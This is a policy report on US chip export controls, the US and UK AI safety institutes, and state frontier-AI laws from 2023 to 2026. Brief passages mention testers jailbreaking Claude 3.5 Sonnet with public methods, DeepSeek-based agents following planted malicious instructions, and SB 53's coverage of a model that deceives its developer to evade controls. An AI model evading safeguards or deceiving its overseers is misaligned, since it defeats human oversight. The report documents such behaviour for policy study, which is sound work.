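A small number of licensed chips probably reached China between about June and November 2026. Nobody has published a figure, but it must be far below 879,868. Unlicensed chips have reportedly reached China too. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had got computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

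The H200 decision seriously loosened the rules but had little effect on shipments, partly because Beijing was turning chips away. The performance limits also stayed in place, so the export controls as a whole do not count as reversed, although the AI Diffusion Rule does.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. China denies that she is a spy, and Huang has said he does not believe she is. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. That same month, Commerce closed much of the rental gap, Mast released the licensing records, and Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, two years after US authorities began investigating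 the company.

Commerce issued the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing chips among several buildings.

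Exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are and who controls those customers. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes the exporter knew about the Chinese use. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show somebody, is exempt.

The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for many to the United Arab Emirates. Commerce therefore repealed a worldwide licensing system and introduced a smaller one in the same document. BIS is accepting comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), and may add more countries.

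In the rule's preamble, BIS claimed that an older control had always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, as well as data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. It advised companies that had broken this control to report themselves. If BIS is right, some of the rental gap was a failure to enforce existing rules.

The scandal probably affected the timing of the restriction, but the idea predated November. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia had already warned in July that such a restriction could have a material effect on its business.

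### The case for the controls, and the industry's case against them

Supporters argue that computing power limits what Chinese developers can build and that China can't yet make up the shortage by itself. In a July 2025 letter, Moolenaar wrote that Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, would produce about 200,000 Ascend 910B processors that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The comparison is crude because the Chinese figure covers one product and assumes no growth over the year before. But even if the actual Chinese figure were ten times higher, the American figure would still be about seven times as large.

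Since 2019, the Netherlands has stopped ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, from selling its most advanced models to China. SMIC makes AI chips with older machines, and according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders think only about 40% of those chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Huawei's progress may be less impressive than it looks. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar wrote in December 2025 that the gains cited to justify H200 sales came from a chip that Huawei had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies.

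Huang's main reply is that a ban helps create the competitor it is supposed to hold back. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei has the home market to itself and can use the revenue to improve its chips and eventually sell them abroad. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since Huang valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. The best evidence for the argument comes from the market for chipmaking tools, where Western restrictions have also pushed Chinese buyers towards local products. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. But the Chinese government wanted a domestic industry anyway, so it's hard to know how much of the growth the controls caused.

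Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and that selling it chips in the meantime only gives it "a big boost." The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) contrasts Amodei's view with Huang's. The disagreement depends largely on whether Chinese companies would come to rely on American chips if they could buy them freely.

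Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases weaken Huang's argument, since a government that limits imports to avoid dependence won't become dependent just because Washington permits the sales. The restrictions are also a slight problem for supporters of the controls, because if the H200 would have helped China so much, Chinese officials would presumably have taken as many as they could get.

The industry also argues that nobody can enforce the controls well. Huang told the Senate committee that the smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer." Events since 2022 partly support him. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the rules, smugglers evaded them, and Chinese developers rented computing power abroad. Each time the government closed one route, it had to require more of companies, and it now expects exporters to know who is using a data centre in another country. Narayanan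 and Kapoor had predicted this kind of escalation. Supporters of the controls mostly see these workarounds instead as a reason for the government to track the chips.

### What Congress wanted

Many members of Congress would have kept the controls tighter than the president did. In 2025 some tried to add the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in early December, and the provision was not in the final text. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion column in The Business Times, treats this as a lobbying victory. The timing doesn't prove that, but Nvidia got what it wanted, and the H200 decision came at around the same time.

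Because the Commerce Department could set chip export controls without a vote in Congress, it could adopt them quickly in 2022 and loosen them easily in 2025. The security rationale did little to protect the controls, because a president could share the goal of preserving America's lead and still decide that selling the chips was the better way to reach it. Trump and Huang claimed that their policy would preserve that lead.

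Several bills would reduce that discretion. The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales, which Congress can block, and a revised version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and notify the government if they suspected diversion. By July 2026, three of the four camps had published calls for chip tracking. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would voluntarily do a little of this by requiring certain cloud providers outside the United States to verify where its chips are.

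The MATCH Act would press allies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to stop selling and servicing a wider range of chipmaking equipment in China. The House version would give them 240 days to align their rules, and the Senate version 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90. The Dutch government and the European Union object. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and toolmakers use income from China to stay ahead of their Chinese rivals. The act would also hit China's large production of older chips for cars and household electronics.

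*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act entered the fiscal 2027 defence bill in July, and that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions. But on 10 November, Reuters still described three chip measures as slated for "possible inclusion" (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, carried by Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

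The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. By mid-October, the Senate version had still passed only in committee.

The Nvidia scandal then made the chip provisions more likely to pass. House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called new limits highly probable. Republican leaders also had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats take over both chambers in January. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's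 *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed a final defence bill. Chip tracking, the congressional power to block sales and the new equipment rules were all still proposals. The controls that the Commerce Department had written remained in force, and the department could change them.

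## Safety institutes and the Biden order, 2023–2026

Government testing bodies, like chip controls, predate the plans that recommend them. Britain and the United States both founded theirs in November 2023, when the closest thing to a set of plans was the expert survey from that spring. A third camp first called for such a body in print two years later. By then the United States had revoked the executive order behind much of its institute's work, and both countries had renamed their institutes.

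### Promises, an order and two institutes

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made promises at the White House that carried no penalty if broken. They said they would let outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, and publish what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies signed up in September.

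Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, turned part of this into a legal duty. Companies training models above a compute threshold had to tell the government about their training runs, their protection of the weights, and their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. For these requirements, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. For those rules, it relied on the emergency economic powers that presidents use for sanctions.

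These duties were fairly light. A company had to hand over its test results, but it could still release a model that had done badly. Most of the order instructed federal agencies on matters such as discrimination, privacy and visas for AI specialists. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing models. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. The reporting duty was in force for about a year, and no company is known to have faced a penalty under it.

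Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London two days after the order, which did not itself create the institute. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, where it took on much of the testing work the order had assigned to NIST.

Harris was in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the UK AI Safety Institute that day. It grew out of a government taskforce that already had £100 million and had been hiring researchers from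 AI companies since the summer, so Britain started with more money and more technical staff than the United States.

### Testing agreements and a missing statute

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their testing bodies, and an international network of institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. China, whose counterpart is a loose association of research institutions, is not a member of the network.

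In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The first joint American and British test under this arrangement covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes tested the model's biological, cyber and software development capabilities, and the safeguards meant to stop it from answering dangerous questions. The American testers got around the safeguards in most cases using methods anyone could find online. The institutes published their results four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The test showed that a government body could examine a commercial model before release and report an unflattering result, but neither institute could have delayed the release because of what it found.

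Two bills in Congress in 2024 would have established the US institute in law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved one in July, and the House science committee approved the other, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, in September. In October more than 60 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter urging Congress to pass legislation by the end of the year. Neither bill got a vote in the full House or Senate, and both lapsed in January 2025. Congress did give the institute up to $10 million, but it let the Commerce Department decide whether to have an institute at all.

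### Two new names in 2025

The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. This ended the reporting duty and the unfinished rule that went with it. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived because they did not depend on the order. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, and for several months it was unclear whether the administration would keep the institute.

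Britain renamed its institute first, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not deal with bias or free speech. He also gave it a team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to study how criminals use AI. But the institute kept studying how AI systems might escape human control, and in July it started a £15 million fund for alignment research.

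The American change, in June, went further. In an opinion piece, Paulo Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. Others thought the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. The center's list of tasks gives some support to both readings. The table compares the institute's tasks under Biden with those in the Department of Commerce's June 2025 statement.

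| Task | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models by agreement with developers | Yes | Yes, in unclassified evaluations | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Among several kinds of risk | The main focus, as "demonstrable risks" | Kept and given priority |
| Guidance for industry | On safety and security | On security, plus help with voluntary standards | Narrowed |
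| Joint work with defence and security agencies | Yes, through a taskforce | Yes | Kept |
| Discrimination, privacy and labelling of AI-generated content | Yes | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Technical guidance for regulators | Yes | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Testing foreign models for backdoors and foreign influence | No specific task | Yes | Added |
| Assessing international AI competition | No specific task | Yes | Added |
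| Work abroad | Common testing methods with other institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and seeking US dominance of standards | Replaced |

The testing programme therefore continued almost unchanged, despite changes to nearly everything around it. In September 2025, CAISI released its first prominent publication under the new mandate, an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The finding was useful to anyone choosing a model and to the administration, which wanted other countries to buy American models.

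Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 confirmed CAISI's role. It told the center to work with developers to evaluate leading American models for national-security risks, but it put no duties on developers. It also told the center to check whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party's positions, and recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guide to managing AI risks.

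By then, only the halt camp had published what amounted to a request for a government testing body. The camp got much less than it wanted, because CAISI could examine a model only if the company agreed.

### The center loses ground in 2026

By spring 2026 the administration had become much more worried about what AI models could do. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, to about 50 organisations. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law-firm account published on Mondaq, credits Mythos and a similar OpenAI system with reshaping the administration's approach. Despite the growing concern, CAISI, the government's main tester of unreleased models, lost influence.

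In April a former Anthropic researcher became the center's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor stayed a few months. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center with him. In May the center announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, and the White House told it to take the announcement down until a new executive order was ready.

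In late May the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for that order, then cancelled it after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former AI adviser David Sacks objected overnight. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Sacks called the draft "just something doomers wanted." Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with a model before its release to trusted partners, and the final order allowed up to 30.

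The published order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives security agencies the leading role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must design the testing scheme and a classified method for measuring a model's cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

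Within about a week, Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally, but a civilian body that can publish its results informs people outside government, which a classified process doesn't do. The pause lasted, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The administration finished the voluntary testing scheme that month but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

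The scheme is legally voluntary, but companies may not feel free to refuse. In June the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model to government-approved users. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described the new reviews as "nominally voluntary." A company that depends on federal contracts and export licences has good reasons to agree.

In late September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. By mid-October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in under three years. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed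 the move on poor coordination with Commerce. Earlier that month Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the force has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks, including standards, which had been the center's field.

Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or bury the center's findings to please the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and money. Neither arrangement provides a standard process for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Kapoor told the news agency that nobody has one. Earlier methods checked only the final result,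 such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way.

The center still does some work in public. On 28 October the company Scale AI, rather than the center, published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center.

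### Bills to put the center into law

As of 4 December 2026, the American center has about $10 million a year and no permanent director; the head of NIST is its acting director. No statute establishes the center, and it has no power to demand a model from a developer. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would establish it in statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but would not give it any power over developers. The bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right number.

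The full House has not passed the bill, which will lapse on 3 January. Obernolte's broader draft with Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026), which makes it much more contentious. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for safety legislation but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

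By the time the committee voted on the bill in June 2026, three camps had asked for a public testing body. Both relevant committees had already approved similar bills in 2024, before any of the plans asked for such a body. Despite the camps' agreement, the bill has so far advanced no further than the 2024 bills did.

If testing becomes compulsory, the center may have no part in it. Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the NSA would do the reviews. Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk. The bill would let a company release its model if the government missed its deadline, so the reviewers would need enough staff to finish on time.

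### Britain and the other institutes

Britain's institute has fared better. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the American center, and by 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff. It has stayed within the science and technology department through a change of governing party and a change in its own name. But its legal position is just as weak, because no statute establishes it and ministers could close it. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still relies on companies' cooperation to test models.

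Japan opened a safety institute in February 2024 within a public agency that promotes information technology. The institute mostly writes testing guides and has no power over companies. South Korea opened its own in November 2024, inside a state research institute. Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the safety institute a legal basis that its British and American counterparts lack, but a government ministry has the power to enforce the act.

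The EU's AI Office is the only member of the network that is both a testing body and a regulator. Under the AI Act it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. It is the closest of these bodies to what the halt camp wants, though far from a system in which nobody may build a powerful model without permission.

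The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has moved toward the American approach. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Why the institute outlasted the order

Revoking Biden's order could not close the US institute, because the order hadn't created it and its funding came through NIST. Lutnick could have closed it himself but kept it. He may have done so because its work was voluntary, developers liked it, it could be presented as a security body, or it cost very little.

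The explanation that testing survived because it was voluntary fits the record well. The administration ended the duty to report to the government and soon afterwards announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, both of which bound companies. It kept the testing, which companies could refuse. When it wanted more testing in 2026, it again made the scheme voluntary. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the institute's guidance on discrimination and content labelling was also voluntary, and those subjects disappeared from its mandate.

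Support from developers helps to explain the difference. The companies had signed a letter supporting the institute in 2024, when they had little to gain from pleasing an outgoing government. MacKenzie credited its survival in 2025 partly to backing from industry groups and from lawmakers of both parties. His organisation had helped to organise the letter, so he was not neutral, but the signatures are on record. In 2026 OpenAI again lobbied officials to preserve the center's power. The companies get free expertise on weapons risks, which they can't easily hire, and a single place to deal with the government. They would probably be less enthusiastic about a center that could block a release, so it is hard to separate their support from the voluntary terms. Their influence is also limited, since OpenAI could not get the public reports restarted.

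The security label explains what the center was asked to do better than it explains why the center survived. Nearly all the tasks the administration added in 2025 concerned security or competition with China. But the institute had already lasted more than four months under Trump with "safety" in its name. Britain made much the same change though no one was threatening to close its institute, so a new label isn't good evidence that a body needed saving. In 2026 the emphasis on security worked against the center, because once officials saw model testing as a matter of national security, the NSA had a stronger claim to the work than a small office in a standards agency.

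Low cost is the weakest explanation for the center's survival. Closing it would have saved almost nothing, but the administration cut many small programmes in 2025, and Britain has kept a much more expensive institute. The small budget did more to limit the center's work than to protect it. With $10 million and no statutory basis, the center could do little to resist when the White House removed its director and stopped its reports.

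## Frontier transparency and audit laws, 2024–2026

After Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, federal testing of AI models relied on companies' consent. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union imposed legal duties on frontier developers. The American laws grew out of California's failed bill, SB 1047.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm," roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

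The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, would have imposed most of its duties before training began. Developers would have had to protect the model from theft, publish a redacted safety protocol, and be able to shut down the model and every copy they controlled. From 2026 they would also have needed an independent audit every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train such a model.

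If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sued for damages.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, backed SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Center for AI Safety also backed it, and its advocacy arm was a co-sponsor, which in California means an outside group that helps write and promote a bill.

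The leading developers disagreed about SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on 21 August that it opposed the bill and supported federal regulation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation, and the company warned that developers might leave California, according to The Decoder. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic had asked for changes and got some of them. It then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting, Fortune (2024) reported.

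Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and rejected the argument that the state had no role. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

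The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Governor Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, which the Chamber's president said would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

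Almost no transition plans existed at this point, and *Situational Awareness* did not ask for published safety plans or audits.

### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, to lead a study of how California should regulate frontier models. Their group's report, published in June 2025, recommended more public information about risks, incident reporting, third-party assessments, and whistleblower protections.

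The group argued for disclosure partly by pointing to the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer. AI companies likewise know far more about their models than anyone else does. The group also noted that many existing whistleblower protections cover only employees who report something illegal, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

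Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It originally contained whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster, and he added the transparency duties after the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto. The table compares the two bills, using the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
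|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; damages, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeats | No duty of care; up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure rules or of the company's own framework |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None |
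| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None; companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Published safety plans | Required, with redactions | Required, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors' staff and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
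| State oversight | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also produce a report for each new model summarising the risk assessments. Every three months or so, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. SB 1047 did not require this summary, but it did require developers to assess a model's safety before using it internally.

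SB 53 defines a reportable incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 counted the theft or escape of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while SB 53 counts it only if somebody dies or is injured. But SB 53 also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### What Wiener gave up

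The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists amendments made in the bill's last months "to address opposition concerns." They removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and ended the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. They also dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models for internal use.

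The amendments also removed the requirement for annual audits, which was due to start in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written in an earlier analysis that this date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed the signed law as a move towards "trust but verify," although it no longer included the audits that would have provided most of the verification.

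Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Several trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless Wiener made further changes, and wanted companies to get at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalised. Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest names put millions of dollars into a late campaign against the bill. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the law's path towards harmonisation with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

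Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, that it regulated only the largest models, doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. The new bill kept a compute threshold and reserved most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The business groups pointed out that his own experts had warned against such tests of company size, since a small developer can build a risky model. But SB 53 clearly placed a lighter burden on developers. It dropped liability, audits and the shutdown duty, and mostly required practices that Anthropic said it and other leading companies already followed.

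Newsom also had a political reason to act. His office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as filling a gap left by the federal government. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he offered it to other states as a blueprint.

By then the normal-technology camp had asked in print for transparency rules, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The slowdown camp had not yet done so in a plan, but the AI Futures Project was a registered supporter of the bill. The Future of Life Institute was too, and one of its leaders, Anthony Aguirre, wrote one of the halt camp's plans. Support for a particular bill is weaker evidence than a request in a plan, because a group may back whatever is available. Still, counting Hendrycks' group, which had sponsored SB 1047, groups tied to three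 camps had publicly supported at least one of the two California bills.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's was still considering SB 53. The New York bill resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did. It barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

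Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to decide on the act. By then California had a milder law, and the industry wanted New York to match it. Investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had funded a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the act's two main sponsors, when he ran for Congress.

Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would rewrite it in the new year. New York governors often sign bills on such terms. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." Andrews, writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, attributes the changes to pressure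 from technology companies, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

New York's governor signed the rewritten RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The new text replaced the original entirely and dropped its ban on deploying dangerous models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and that the law now uses the same revenue test as California's to determine which companies it covers. The section headings listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* include none on whistleblowers.

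New York kept or added a few terms stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must disclose who owns them. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will carry out the act and can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This lets New York add detail without new legislation, and California has no equivalent.

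OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the act when Hochul signed it, and said they would prefer a federal law. A month earlier, the slowdown and normal-technology camps had asked in a joint article for disclosure of safety measures and faster information about incidents. The legislature had passed the stronger version of the act five months before that article, and Hochul weakened it despite the camps' agreement.

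As of 4 December 2026, the RAISE Act is legally binding but not in force. Its duties start on 1 January 2027, unless Congress or a court blocks the state laws first.

### Illinois requires audits

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 29 May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Most of the act resembles the California and New York laws. It adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

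Audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028. Most other provisions apply a year earlier, though Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the safety framework provision also applies from 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the penalties are the same as New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that.

An Illinois auditor checks only whether a company has obeyed the act, whereas the joint article in Asterisk proposed that auditors examine the AI systems themselves. A developer with a weak safety framework could presumably pass a compliance audit by following that framework carefully. But the audit should catch a company whose practices differ from what it publishes, which outsiders can rarely do.

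Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but were "captive to special interests," the Daily Herald reported. Illinois lawmakers hoped that the states could together set a national standard. They estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, so the strictest requirement in any of the three may become the practical minimum everywhere.

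The slowdown and normal technology camps had both asked for independent audits before Illinois legislators voted. A measure needs the support of three camps to count as shared, so audits do not qualify, but this is the clearest case among these state laws of opposed groups agreeing on a requirement before a government adopted it.

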